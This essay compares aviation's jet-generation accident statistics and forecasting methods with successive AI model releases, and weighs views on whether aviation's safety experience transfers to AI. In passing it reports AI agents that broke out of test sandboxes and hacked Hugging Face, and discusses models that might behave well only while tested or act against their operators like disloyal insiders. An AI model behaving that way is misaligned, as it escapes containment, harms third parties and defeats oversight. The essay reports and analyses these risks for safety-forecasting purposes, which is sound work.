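# Aviation's technology transitions as a guide to successive AI model generations, and where the comparison fails

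## Aircraft generations, AI model generations and forecasts from one to the next

A technology transition is the period in which a new kind of system enters service and replaces the old one. Commercial aviation has gone through several since 1952, when the first jet airliner carried paying passengers, and manufacturers and regulators have counted accidents for most of that time. They use the counts to forecast how many accidents will happen in later years, including years when much of the fleet will be of a newer kind. AI developers replace their models every few months. Anyone who wants to predict how often and how badly the next model will fail has a similar problem and could try the same methods. Those methods rest on assumptions, which are easiest to see in aircraft.

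### Four generations of jet airliner

Airbus, in *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025*, sorts jet airliners into four generations by their cockpit and flight-control technology.

| Generation | In service from | Technology | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | Comet, Boeing 707, DC-8 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots, and autothrottles that control engine power | Boeing 727, DC-9, early 747s |
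| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays (the "glass cockpit"), computers that manage navigation, warnings of terrain ahead | Boeing 757 and 767, most 737s |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire: computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and keep the aircraft within safe limits | Airbus A320, Boeing 777 and 787 |

Airbus groups aircraft by equipment, not age, so it places the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, in generation 3 with the 737s of the 1980s. Boeing has used different groups. The 2001 edition of its *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* has a separate group for early wide-bodied aircraft, and puts the fly-by-wire A320 in one "current" group with the 757 and the MD-80, which have conventional controls. A generation's accident rate therefore depends partly on who defines the generation. Airbus has a commercial interest in its own definitions, since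 its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025.

People usually conclude from these transitions that a new technology removes some kinds of accident, introduces others that nobody had listed in advance, and is most dangerous early in its service.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, ordered airlines to fit an alarm that sounds when an aircraft gets too close to the ground. Earl Weener, a safety engineer at Boeing, wrote in *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (1992) that before the order, US airlines had been flying several aircraft a year into terrain. Such accidents then fell to zero and stayed there for years. But early versions of the alarm gave many false warnings, and pilots began checking a warning before acting on it, even though they often had only a few seconds to pull up.

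The early jets are the standard example of a hazard missing from the list. The de Havilland Comet was the first pressurized jet airliner. One broke up in the air in January 1954 and another in April, killing 56 people in all. Investigators found that the January crash was caused by metal fatigue, after repeated pressurization cracked the cabin at the corner of a squarish window, and they thought the April crash had the same cause. According to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the company had tested a cabin for fatigue, and it survived 16,000 pressure cycles against a planned life of 10,000. But de Havilland had earlier pumped the same cabin to twice its working pressure, which hardened the metal around the windows. The aircraft it sold had not been treated this way and lasted about 1,000 flights. After the January crash, engineers modified the fleet against every cause they could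 imagine, but they did not think of cabin fatigue, and the second Comet broke up 16 days after flights resumed.

Automated flight control introduced a different kind of hazard. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), a report by an FAA team, found that highly automated airliners generally had a better safety record than the previous generation. But conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot contributed to the crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya in 1994, which killed 264 people. Pilots told the FAA team that the automation often did things they had not expected. Kathy Abbott of NASA told FlightGlobal about "new types of human error", chiefly mode confusion, in which pilots lose track of what the automation is set to do. This can happen when the autopilot has no fault, so checking for broken parts will not reveal the hazard.

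The evidence that aircraft are more dangerous when new is a little weaker than the popular version of the lesson suggests. Allianz's 2014 *Global Aviation Safety Study*, produced with Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, reports that aircraft have historically had more accidents when first introduced and again near the end of their design life. By its count, design failures destroyed four of 21 Comets within two years, and the Boeing 707 had nine fatal accidents in its first five years. But both were first-generation jets, and Weener offered another explanation for their accidents. He said that these jets landed faster and needed longer runways than the propeller aircraft they replaced, and that their designers were applying older technology to a new environment. Some of the early danger may therefore have been specific to the first jets rather than common to new aircraft. Airbus's published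 curves cannot settle the matter, because each starts in a generation's tenth year with an average over the first decade, which would smooth out an early peak.

### Exposure, failure rate and stability

Busy years tend to have more accidents, so a raw count of accidents is a poor guide to safety. Forecasters therefore use the failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use over which they were counted. Exposure is usually measured in flights for aircraft, and might be measured in prompts, the requests that users send, for an AI model.

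Suppose a fleet makes 20 million flights in a year and loses 10 aircraft. Its failure rate is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5 losses per million flights. If airlines plan 24 million flights for next year, the forecast is 0.5 × 24 = 12 losses.

That calculation is based on last year's flights being a fair sample of next year's. This works if the failure rate stays the same or drifts predictably over the forecast period. (Statisticians call such a process stationary, or trend-stationary if it drifts along a known line.) If the rate has fallen by 10% a year for a decade, for example, the forecaster uses 0.45 and expects about 11 losses. But if airlines replace half the fleet with aircraft of an unfamiliar design, the old rate applies to only half of the flights, and gives 6 losses for them. The true rate for the other half might be 0.1 or 5, so the total could be anywhere from 7 losses to 66. More years of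 data on the old aircraft would not narrow that range. The forecaster would need data from flights of the new design, or some reason to think that it fails like the old one.

Aviation has had long periods of the stability that this arithmetic requires. By Weener's figures, the worldwide rate of hull losses (accidents that destroy an aircraft or damage it beyond economic repair) stayed close to 1.5 per million flights for the 15 years up to 1990. Annual counts still vary widely. Airbus counted 12 hull losses in 2024 and 6 in 2025, though flights rose from 33.6 to 35.2 million. With numbers this small, a gap that wide would occur by chance in about one pair of years in four, even if flying had become no safer. Airbus therefore uses a ten-year moving average, which suits a technology that stays in service for decades.

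The choice of exposure measure also matters. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) uses departures, because accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight-hours, passenger miles or the number of aircraft in service. In Weener's data for the 1980s, about two-thirds of hull losses happened during takeoff, initial climb, final approach and landing, which take up six minutes of a typical 100-minute flight. A flight has one takeoff and one landing whatever its length, which explains the stronger correlation with departures. AI has no obvious equivalent of the departure. A request for a recipe and a request that starts a day of unattended work on a company's servers each count as one prompt, so a rate per prompt can change merely because people start to ask for different things.

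Counting the failures also takes judgment. An airline may scrap an old aircraft over damage that it would have repaired on a young one, so the threshold for a hull loss falls as a fleet ages. Airbus and Boeing both left the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, out of their statistics for that year because investigators had not yet classified its cause. These distortions are small, and aviation has agreed definitions and official investigators. There is much less agreement about what counts as a failure in an AI model and who establishes that one happened.

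### What changes between two AI models

A model generation is a released AI model, or family of models, that replaces an earlier one from the same developer, as OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 in 2023. Aviation uses the term more broadly. Each of the four jet generations, which began 8 to 16 years apart, includes aircraft types from several manufacturers. A model generation is one company's product, so it is closer to a single aircraft type.

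Training, size, tools and safeguards can all change between one model generation and the next. Training is the most basic of these. Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, first on a vast body of text and then with examples and scores that reward the answers they want. A change at either stage can affect the model's behavior on any task, including tasks the developer was not trying to improve. A model with more parameters, or one trained with more computation, may do things its predecessor could not, and the predecessor's record will contain no failures at those things. If a model gains tools that let it run code, send messages or spend money, its mistakes can be wrong actions as well as wrong text. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. A better filter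 can lower the failure rate even if the model stays the same, and users who find a way around the filter can raise the rate again.

Developers often change several of these at once. When the new generation then fails more or less often than the old one, it is hard to tell which change was responsible, which makes it hard to predict whether the effect will carry over to the generation after that.

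An update, by contrast, is a change to a model already in use. The developer might train it a little further, rewrite the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, connect a new tool or adjust a filter, and may well keep the model's name. Aviation has updates too. For example, the 1975 order put warning equipment into existing aircraft, and de Havilland modified its Comets between the two crashes of 1954. But mechanics have to work through a fleet one aircraft at a time, while a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch all its users to the altered version at once, and they may not notice. Models that people download are an exception, since each copy stays the same until its owner replaces it. If a model changes in March, a forecaster who uses its failure rate for the whole year is pooling two systems under one name, and that rate may not accurately describe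 either version.

### Forecasting practices and the four differences

Aviation has several ways of estimating future risk, and only some of them use past accident rates.

- Extrapolating rates means carrying a past failure rate, or its trend, forward and multiplying by the expected exposure, as in the example of the 24 million flights.
- A fleet-mix projection takes each generation's own rate and weights it by that generation's expected share of flights. Airbus expects the overall rate to keep falling as generation 4 aircraft, already the safest and the most used, fly a larger share.
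- Hazard analysis with probability targets starts from the design: engineers list the system's functions, how each can fail and how bad the result would be, and have to show that the worst outcomes are extremely unlikely.
- Fleet risk estimates come after a first accident, when analysts work out how many more to expect if the same type keeps flying unrepaired, so that a regulator can decide whether to ground it.
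- Precursor monitoring tracks minor events that share causes with serious accidents, such as the 265 approaches outside set limits that one airline found in flight-recorder data from 2,100 flights, according to Weener.
- In prospective hazard listing, specialists study a change that is still on its way and write down the hazards it could bring, before there is any record to consult.
- Staged entry into service begins with restricted operations and widens them as evidence of safety accumulates.

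A practice from this list can be sound for aircraft and still fail for AI models, because the two differ in four ways that affect forecasts.

Experience with old airliners is relevant to new ones because every generation obeys the same physics and airliners come in a small number of designs. A new AI model, however, comes from a new training run, and no theory as well tested as that physics links its failures to those of the previous model.

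New aircraft also take years to develop. A regulator must approve a new design before it can carry passengers, a step called type certification. In 1994, *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* put the time from a programme's go-ahead to certification at four to five years. AI developers can release several models in that time.

An airliner has the narrow job of carrying people and cargo between runways, and engineers can list nearly everything it must do. A general-purpose model's tasks depend on what its users think to ask.

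An aircraft's design largely determines its behavior, so test results from one aircraft apply to others built and maintained the same way. An AI model's behavior depends on the wording of a request, the earlier conversation and the tools available, and it may differ when the model detects that it is being tested.

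## Three views on whether aviation's experience applies to AI models

People who compare AI models with aircraft mostly accept that the two differ, but they disagree about which differences matter. Some expect AI to become safe the way flying did, as engineers find and correct faults that appear in use. Others would copy aviation's institutions and paperwork without drawing on its accident statistics. A third group thinks the comparison fails for the dangers that matter most.

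### Safety through refinement in service

Yann LeCun has made the optimistic case most often. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded his own company, AMI Labs. He usually compares AI to the turbojet. According to TechSpot, he told the BBC that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because it hadn't been invented yet, and that turbojets later became "incredibly reliable and safe". In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post that collects his views, he says AI will become safe as cars and airplanes did, through "a process of iterative refinement". He accepts that mistakes along the way could injure people, but says they "will not wipe out humanity". He doesn't claim this will be easy, and adds that making jetliners reliable wasn't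 either.

This argument combines two claims. One is that engineers can't make a machine safe before they have at least a plausible design for it. The other is that the early failures will be small enough to survive and learn from.

The Comet supports the first claim fairly well, since engineers found its metal fatigue only after aircraft had broken up in flight. But few people were at risk in the jet's early years. The first turbojet aircraft flew in 1939, and none carried paying passengers for another 13 years. AI developers can release a new model to millions of people on its first day.

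LeCun supports the second claim by arguing that AI improves step by step in many fields, so no system that can dominate humanity will suddenly appear. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, covers the October 2026 talk in Seoul where he made this argument. He also said there that AI development, given suitable safety standards, is safer than building jets.

LeCun has explained recent accidents in the same spirit. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable". He thinks the agents did what people had asked, and he blames badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the tests.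 Michael I. Jordan, another pioneer of machine learning, also blames bad engineering. But he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. If Jordan is right, AI developers still lack a discipline that other industries already had, and they won't necessarily gain it by keeping models in service longer.

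James Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, explains how refinement works in more detail in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (October 2025). He writes that for a long time the industry learned mainly from accidents. For example, manufacturers added a warning after pilots crashed because they forgot to lower the landing gear. In 1997 companies, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which looks for hazards before they cause accidents. Its members agreed that airlines would share their data and not compete on safety. Analysts now study recordings from ordinary flights and can see, for instance, that approaches to a particular runway are getting too fast or poorly aligned. Anyone who works in the system can also report a problem anonymously and without punishment. Higgins puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US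 airline at less than 1 in 98 million.

He thinks AI companies resemble the early airlines because each works on safety separately and mostly reacts to mistakes. He proposes a joint body of companies, regulators and academics, and a button in every AI product for reporting false or unsafe output to both the developer and that body.

Higgins's history is good evidence that shared data help, but weaker evidence that safety improves by itself as experience accumulates. The safety team came 45 years after the first jet airliner carried passengers, and the hull-loss rate fell little during a long period before 1990 despite a great many flights. Learning is still patchy. Half of international accident investigations have no final report, according to Ryan's *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports* (2026). AI is much further behind. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting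 Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent agent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already have reporting rules.

The best reply to LeCun is about how much warning people will get. He has said that, at worst, nobody will find a way to make advanced AI systems safe and "we won't deploy them". One commenter in *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a discussion of LeCun's exchanges with his critics, points out that this means people will see the threat in time and stop, which is different from saying there is no threat. The disagreement is about how much warning they will get, and how reliably a company like Meta would stop building if it had no good way to make its systems safe. The commenter thought it more than 10% likely that AI could surge ahead within months, depending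 on how that is defined, which would leave little time to adapt.

Aviation's record on stopping is mixed. The Comet's operators stopped flying it after the first crash of 1954 but resumed before anyone had found the cause.

LeCun's own account of language models raises another problem for the turbojet argument. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that developers correct a model by training it on expert answers to common questions. But people can ask endless questions, so training will always miss some unusual ones, and on those a model that seemed brilliant can produce nonsense. Refinement worked for jets partly because one flight is so much like the next. If LeCun is right, developers could correct a model's failures for years and still find new ones at a steady rate.

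In the same conversation he says that advanced machine intelligence still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. If he is right, the design that engineers will eventually refine doesn't exist yet, and the failures of current models may be as poor a guide to its failures as those of propeller aircraft were to the Comet's. His view is a reason to expect that AI will eventually be safe, but it doesn't help much in forecasting the next model.

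### Aviation's institutions without its numbers

A more cautious position is that AI developers should copy how aviation organizes safety, regardless of what they conclude from its accident rates. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) studied four industries for lessons about legal responsibility for AI. They would adopt aviation's thorough documentation, clear human accountability and independent third-party checks. They doubt that its technical standards will transfer, because an AI model may gain unforeseen abilities, be dangerous while still in development, or be used in ways nobody planned. They also argue that extensive documentation has helped aviation to innovate, since companies that keep good records better understand their legal position if something goes wrong.

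But records can serve two conflicting purposes. Higgins wants people to report problems without fear, because otherwise they would keep quiet. Kierans and colleagues want records that help establish who was at fault. They cite a 1932 case in which a US court found that a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. A court might likewise judge an AI developer by what is reasonable, not just by what its competitors do. An engineer who knows that a record could be used to establish fault might hesitate to write down a near miss.

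Aviation handles the conflict by separating investigation from liability. Under international rules, accident investigators look for causes to prevent future accidents and don't assign blame, while courts decide liability. AI regulators could similarly protect the person who reports an incident while still holding the company responsible for its conduct. This would probably bring in many more reports, which would help people learn from incidents but make forecasting harder. The number of reported incidents could double after people gain protection, even if the model fails as often as before.

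In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) accepts that aviation's software rules can't apply to an AI model itself, but argues that aviation's experience does transfer to the documents people write to govern models. The rules require engineers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, which nobody can do for parameters that come out of training. A model can also give different answers to identical inputs. The governing documents, such as a model's standing instructions or the file that tells a coding agent how to work on a project, are fixed texts that someone can check before use.

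Zietsman would apply three of aviation's demands to such documents: the writer should connect each rule to a way of checking it, say what evidence would be enough, and state when the document stops being valid.

The last demand comes from DO-330, aviation's standard for the software tools that engineers use in certification. If the tool, its requirements and its surroundings are all unchanged, its approval stands. If only the surroundings have changed, the applicant has to show that the new ones are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant has to requalify at least the parts the change affects. So the approval lapses unless someone shows that it still holds. Zietsman says AI practice is usually the reverse, with people assuming that a deployment is fine until something goes wrong. Under a rule like DO-330's, every new model generation and many updates would require someone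 to check again whether the approval still holds.

Zietsman adds an example from ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Engineers can check that its neural network matches a table of correct responses for every possible input. But the table assumes perfect sensors, limits on how aircraft maneuver, and another aircraft that cooperates. If one of those assumptions fails, the proof of safety no longer holds, even if the network matches the table perfectly. Zietsman suggests that governing documents should list their assumptions too, though he presents this as an idea for further research.

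To show the need for all this, Zietsman had five AI models score 34 real governing documents on seven principles. The average total was about 2.6 out of 7, and 32 of the documents scored below half marks. None had an expiry condition. These results need some care, because Zietsman created the scoring system, PromptQ, and he promotes it in his paper. He admits that finding a gap with PromptQ doesn't validate it. No document earned the point for one of the seven principles, which also lowers every total. The missing expiry conditions are the most convincing result, because anyone can look for them without accepting the rest of the framework.

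Zietsman accepts the objection that a complete document can't make an unpredictable system behave predictably. He claims only that a stated expiry condition gives people an occasion they would otherwise lack to review the system. That is sensible, but it works only if someone notices when the condition is met. A company might promise to review its instructions whenever the model changes, and the developer might then alter the model on its own servers without telling anyone. Zietsman also has no data yet on whether systems with better documents fail less often, so a high score is not yet a reason to raise or lower a forecast.

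Institutions also depend on cooperation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor models in use, verify claims about them and enforce rules on them. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already run commercially, but their readiness is judged on the assumption that the company cooperates and users have low to medium capability. The paper rates none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that deploys a model itself. Aviation regulators have an easier task because airlines generally want to prevent crashes too.

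### Insider risk and undefined use

Some AI safety researchers think the important failures in AI systems are of a different kind from those in aircraft. Buck Shlegeris has argued that an airliner has a huge number of parts that engineers understand and can test, so the main job is to show that they fail rarely enough in realistic conditions. An AI system may be one or a few large models with fairly simple software around them. Nobody understands the inside of a model the way engineers understand a fuel pump, and the failures that worry him would start there.

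The model might also act against the people who run it, so researchers who share this view consider insider risk a closer comparison. This is the danger that a bank or an intelligence agency faces from its own staff. Such organizations limit what any one person can do, watch for suspicious behavior and plan for the possibility that a trusted person is disloyal.

Suppose a clerk has handled 10,000 payments correctly. If errors were random, that record would be strong evidence that the next payment will be fine. But a clerk who intends to steal may well wait for a large payment on a day when nobody is checking, and until then their record looks the same as an honest clerk's. Accident rates help forecast aircraft safety largely because the causes of failure, such as a faulty fuel pump, don't depend on who is watching.

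In the discussion of his exchanges with critics, LeCun rejects the premise, saying that AI systems would have to be "specifically designed" to want to dominate people and that developers will obviously not design them that way. A commenter replies that this dismisses the possibility of alignment failures, in which a system ends up with aims its developers did not intend. The reply has some force because developers train models by rewarding their output, and different inner workings could earn the same scores.

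The two sides agree more about remedies than about the agents' motives. LeCun blames leaky sandboxes and poor oversight for the hacking of Hugging Face, and an expert on insider risk would also start with tighter containment and closer supervision. Better sandboxes would help whether the agents were following instructions too literally or pursuing some other goal.

The strongest reply to the insider comparison came from another researcher in a debate with Shlegeris and others. This researcher agreed that nobody currently knows how to keep AI systems from becoming adversarial, but called this a gap in skill that alignment research is meant to close, not a permanent feature of AI. Engineers closed a similar gap when they learned enough about metal fatigue to keep pressurized cabins intact. Shlegeris partly agreed. He said he had assumed that people must analyze AI systems as possible adversaries,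 and that in theory someone could make a convincing case for safety without doing so.

Another participant thought that even an opaque and very powerful model might support a safety case (a structured argument with evidence) that put the risk at around 1 to 5%. The evidence might come from strict controls on what the model can do, experiments that deliberately create misbehaving models, and monitors that look for deception. The participant still called that level of risk horrifying. No regulator would certify an airliner on an argument that left a 5% chance of disaster, though the figure isn't directly comparable with an airline passenger's 1 in 98 million risk because it covers a whole technology rather than one person's risk in flying.

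For now, the skill-gap reply is a hope about research, so it can't help much with the next model or the one after that. But the insider comparison could become outdated if researchers learn to read a model's aims from its inner workings, because they could then test those aims directly instead of inferring them from good behavior.

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of software-based systems, objects to the aviation comparison for a different reason. She argues that safety engineering requires a defined use. Her argument applies even if a model never turns against anyone. An engineer can't judge how dangerous a failure is without knowing what the system is for, who depends on it and what happens when it stops. A wrong number that is harmless in a poem could kill someone in a prescription. An airliner's manufacturer can answer those questions before the design begins, but the developer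 of a general-purpose model mostly can't.

One answer is to assess each use separately. A hospital that uses a model to summarize patient records can define the task, the patients and the consequences of an error. The argument for following aviation is strongest for specific uses like this. MIT News' *Stratospheric safety standards* describes how Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies AI and medicine, and Julie Shah, a professor of aeronautics, came to think aviation might guide the regulation of AI in health care. They want to protect marginalized patients from biased models, a much narrower problem than the safety of a model in general.

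But a model can be safe in one application and still be unsafe in others. Kierans and colleagues distinguish the risks of a particular use, such as screening job applicants, from risks that come with a model's underlying abilities. If a text model unexpectedly learns to help with cyberattacks, every product built on it has that ability, including the hospital's. Assessing uses one by one would deal with much of Khlaaf's objection, but not with the risks that come from the model's abilities.

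### Disagreements about policy and about forecasting

People who seem to disagree about whether aviation's experience applies to AI are often answering different questions. Some are asking what governments and companies should do, while others are asking whether anyone can predict how often the next model will fail. The analogy can help with policy even if it is a poor basis for prediction.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, a comparison that critics often dismiss because the two are so different. Hatz found that many uses of the comparison don't depend on close similarity. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for describing rivalry between states, offers cautionary examples of approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even learning that a successful nuclear policy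 would not work for AI is useful.

The aviation comparison can be useful even where AI differs from aviation. Higgins's joint safety body would be worth having even if nobody could predict the next model's failures, and perhaps more so, since people would then depend on hearing about problems quickly. The researcher who called opacity a gap in skill treats aviation as a standard for AI to meet, and defends the comparison because AI falls short of it. Passengers expect engineers to have measured the risk of flying and kept it tolerable, while many estimates of the danger from advanced AI are little more than guesses.

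Forecasting is less forgiving. It needs a stable failure rate, and a general resemblance between the two industries doesn't provide one.

People can also agree about forecasts and still disagree about policy. LeCun opposes calls to slow AI development, while people who fear a disloyal model often want far more caution. Neither side can give a failure rate for the next model generation. They disagree mostly about how bad an unpredicted failure could be and whether there would be a chance to recover from it.

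### Four questions that divide the views

The disagreement about forecasting comes down to four questions, and evidence can bear on all of them.

- Does one generation predict the next? Refinement works best if lessons carry over from model to model. If each training run can produce new abilities or new aims, a good record may end with the model that earned it.
- Is there time, and are there enough data, to learn? Higgins's methods need many comparable flights and years in which to study them. LeCun expects gradual progress to allow for this, and his critics think that the warning could be too short.
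- Can anyone list the hazards in advance? Khlaaf's objection is strongest for a general-purpose model and weakest for a single, well-defined use.
- Do test results last? Zietsman would let approval lapse whenever the conditions behind it change. The insider comparison raises a harder possibility, that a model behaves well because someone is testing it.

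## Does the record of one generation predict the next?

Aviation forecasters can judge new airliners by the record of old ones because the same physics applies to all of them and there are few designs to track. At the end of 2002, Boeing counted 33 significant types of large commercial jet in service, from seven manufacturers, excluding those built in the former Soviet Union. Each type builds up a long record, and most new types are closely related to one already flying. The accident figures suggest that forecasts from such records work well for generations established in service but are much less reliable for the first years of a new one.

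### Rates for established generations

Airbus publishes a ten-year moving average of accidents per million flights for each aircraft generation. Generations 1 and 2 have almost left service, so their figures below are the last Airbus recorded.

| Generation | Ten years ending | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1981 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
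| 2 | about 2008 | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 2025 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Each generation ended up safer than the one before it, and Airbus links the largest falls in accident rates to equipment designed to address a known kind of accident. The rate of fatal crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87% from generation 2 to generation 3, which had better navigation equipment and terrain warnings. From generation 3 to generation 4, which introduced fly-by-wire, fatal losses of control in flight fell by 91% and accidents in which an aircraft ran off the runway fell by 60%. According to Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, generation 4 aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, and in the last decade none had a fatal crash into terrain or a fatal loss of control.

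The main causes of death on airliners changed slowly, so engineers could design a system against an old hazard and then check many years of flights to see whether it had worked.

The table overstates what the technology did by itself, though. Generation 1's figures come mostly from the 1970s and reflect the pilot training, airports and air traffic control of that time. Airbus gives part of the credit for the improvement to regulation, training and safety culture. Comparing generations over the same years is fairer. Boeing did this for 1993 to 2002, counting all types of accident, and found 27.4 accidents per million departures for first-generation jets, 5.2 for the second generation, 2.9 for early wide-bodied aircraft and 1.5 for the then-current generation.

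The order is the same, but even this comparison has problems. The first-generation jets had 44 accidents in that decade, which implies only about 1.6 million departures, and by then many of the jets were carrying cargo for small operators. Boeing found that cargo, charter and other unscheduled flights had serious accidents at about twice the rate of scheduled passenger flights. Some of the gap in accident rates between old and new aircraft therefore comes from who flies them and how.

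The cause of the gap between generation 3's and generation 4's accident rates doesn't matter much for a projection based on fleet mix, as long as the gap lasts. Generation 4 made 59% of flights in 2025 and generation 3 made nearly all the rest, so the overall fatal accident rate should be about 0.59 × 0.04 + 0.41 × 0.14, or 0.08 per million flights. The actual rate was 0.09, though that was only three accidents. If generation 4's share rises to 85%, the same calculation gives 0.055. This is a reasonable forecast if both rates hold and no fifth generation, which would have no accident record yet, joins the fleet.

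### The first years of service

Airbus's curves can't be used to estimate a fifth generation's initial accident rate, because each curve begins with a ten-year average that gives more weight to the later years, when there are more flights. Suppose a generation makes 100,000 flights in its first year and loses two aircraft, a rate of 20 per million. Over the next nine years it makes 10 million flights and loses ten. Its first ten-year average is 12 ÷ 10.1, or about 1.2 per million, and the first-year rate can't be worked out from that average.

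Boeing's summaries for 2001 and 2002 include a chart that would fill this gap, but the 2026 edition does not. The chart plots the rate of hull losses and fatal accidents against years since each generation entered service. Neither the 2001 nor the 2002 edition prints the values behind the curves. The rate axis runs to 60 per million departures, which suggests that at least one generation went above 50 per million early in its service, more than ten times the hull-loss rate at which Airbus's record of generation 1 ends. The chart may simply have spare room at the top, but Boeing also describes "dramatic improvements" in fatal accident rates during the first decade of jet travel, which fits an early peak.

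Later types were introduced much more safely. By the end of 2002, the six newest types on Boeing's list, including its own 777 and the Airbus A330, had had no hull losses. Boeing's 2026 table also lists none for the Airbus A380, A220 and A330neo. This supports Weener's suggestion that the first jets were a special case. It also suggests that manufacturers and regulators became better at introducing aircraft, a skill AI developers might acquire too.

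But a new type can still have a worse safety record than its predecessor. The versions of the Boeing 737 are probably aviation's closest match to successive AI model generations, since one manufacturer replaced each with the next. Boeing gives lifetime hull-loss rates of 1.76 per million departures for the original 737s, 0.88 for the versions of the 1980s and 0.16 for those that followed in the late 1990s. The rate for the next version, the 737 MAX, is 0.27.

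That reversal comes from just two crashes. At the previous version's rate, the MAX's roughly 7.4 million departures would produce 1.2 hull losses on average, and two or more would happen by chance about one time in three, so the MAX's lifetime rate is not very unusual. However, both crashes happened within two years of its entry into service, when it had made only a small part of those departures, and both involved the same new flight-control software. A forecaster who had only the record of the older 737s would have had no reason to expect them.

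### Two forecasts for 2005

Some aviation forecasts are old enough to check against what happened. In 1992, Weener projected that the hull-loss rate would keep falling gradually as airlines replaced older aircraft with newer ones, but that traffic would grow faster, so there would be about five more accidents a year by 2005. Jets were making about 12 million flights a year when he wrote, and his rate of 1.5 hull losses per million flights gives about 18 a year. His forecast therefore amounts to roughly 23 hull losses in 2005.

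Boeing's summaries, which cover the same class of aircraft as Weener's article, record 20 hull losses in 2001 and 14 in 2002. For 2005, Airbus reports 0.9 hull losses per million flights and about 23.3 million flights, which works out to about 21 hull losses. The percentages in Boeing's 2026 edition imply about 16 a year from 2006 to 2015. So the count stayed roughly level until 2005 and then fell.

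Weener's forecast for 2005 was fairly accurate. If the expected number of hull losses had been 23, there would be an almost 40% chance of 21 or fewer in a given year, so the 2005 result can't show that he was wrong. The following decade is better evidence that his figure was too high, because that many losses a year never became normal.

People probably partly averted the increase. Weener wrote that the industry should not accept it as inevitable, and that a concerted effort could keep the yearly count level while the rate fell, which is close to what happened. He called for measures such as terrain alarms on every airliner and training for pilots to respond to them at once. Terrain warnings spread and improved, and crashes into terrain became much rarer. This doesn't prove that these efforts averted the increase, because there is no comparable industry that went without them.

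The other forecast was more pessimistic and much less accurate. According to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, the US fatal accident rate stopped falling in the early 1990s, just as the industry expected traffic to double within 15 to 20 years. In remarks published by FlightGlobal, the head of IATA, the airlines' trade association, explained that accidents would double if traffic doubled and the rate stayed the same.

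The predicted number of accidents varied. In 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Are We Destined to Die in the Air?* predicted a major accident every two or three weeks soon after 2000. Time's *Our Regularly Scheduled Crash* reported a Boeing estimate of 20 to 25 fatal hull losses a year by 2005, compared with about 13 a year in the 1980s. The most alarming prediction, recounted in Aviation Week's *Safety Tipping Point*, was a fatal accident every week unless safety improved sharply.

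FlightGlobal's *Airline safety is unquestionably getting better* (2001) called the forecast of one accident a week "highly inaccurate". Airbus's figures imply about nine fatal accidents in 2005, while the forecast implied 52. The estimate in *Time* was also more than double the actual number.

Safety improvements explain only part of this error. Even if the hull-loss rate had stayed at 1.5 per million flights, 2005 traffic would have produced about 35 hull losses, or two every three weeks. Losing an aircraft every week at that rate would have required about 35 million flights a year. Traffic did not reach that level until 2025, so the forecast would have been about 20 years early even at a constant rate. By then the rate had fallen, and Airbus counted six hull losses that year.

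FlightGlobal blamed the forecasters' belief that flying was already so safe that further gains would be hard to find. The world average concealed airlines and regions with much worse records, which left plenty of room for improvement. Deliberate effort probably helped as well. IATA, for example, had a programme to help halve the accident rate between 1995 and 2004. But FlightGlobal dates the fall in the number of accidents from about 1994, before that programme could have had much effect. The forecast was wrong, in other words, and people's efforts then made it more wrong. (Another FlightGlobal article points out that the 1990s had more fatal accidents than the 1980s despite intense safety campaigns. Both can be true if the decade started badly.)

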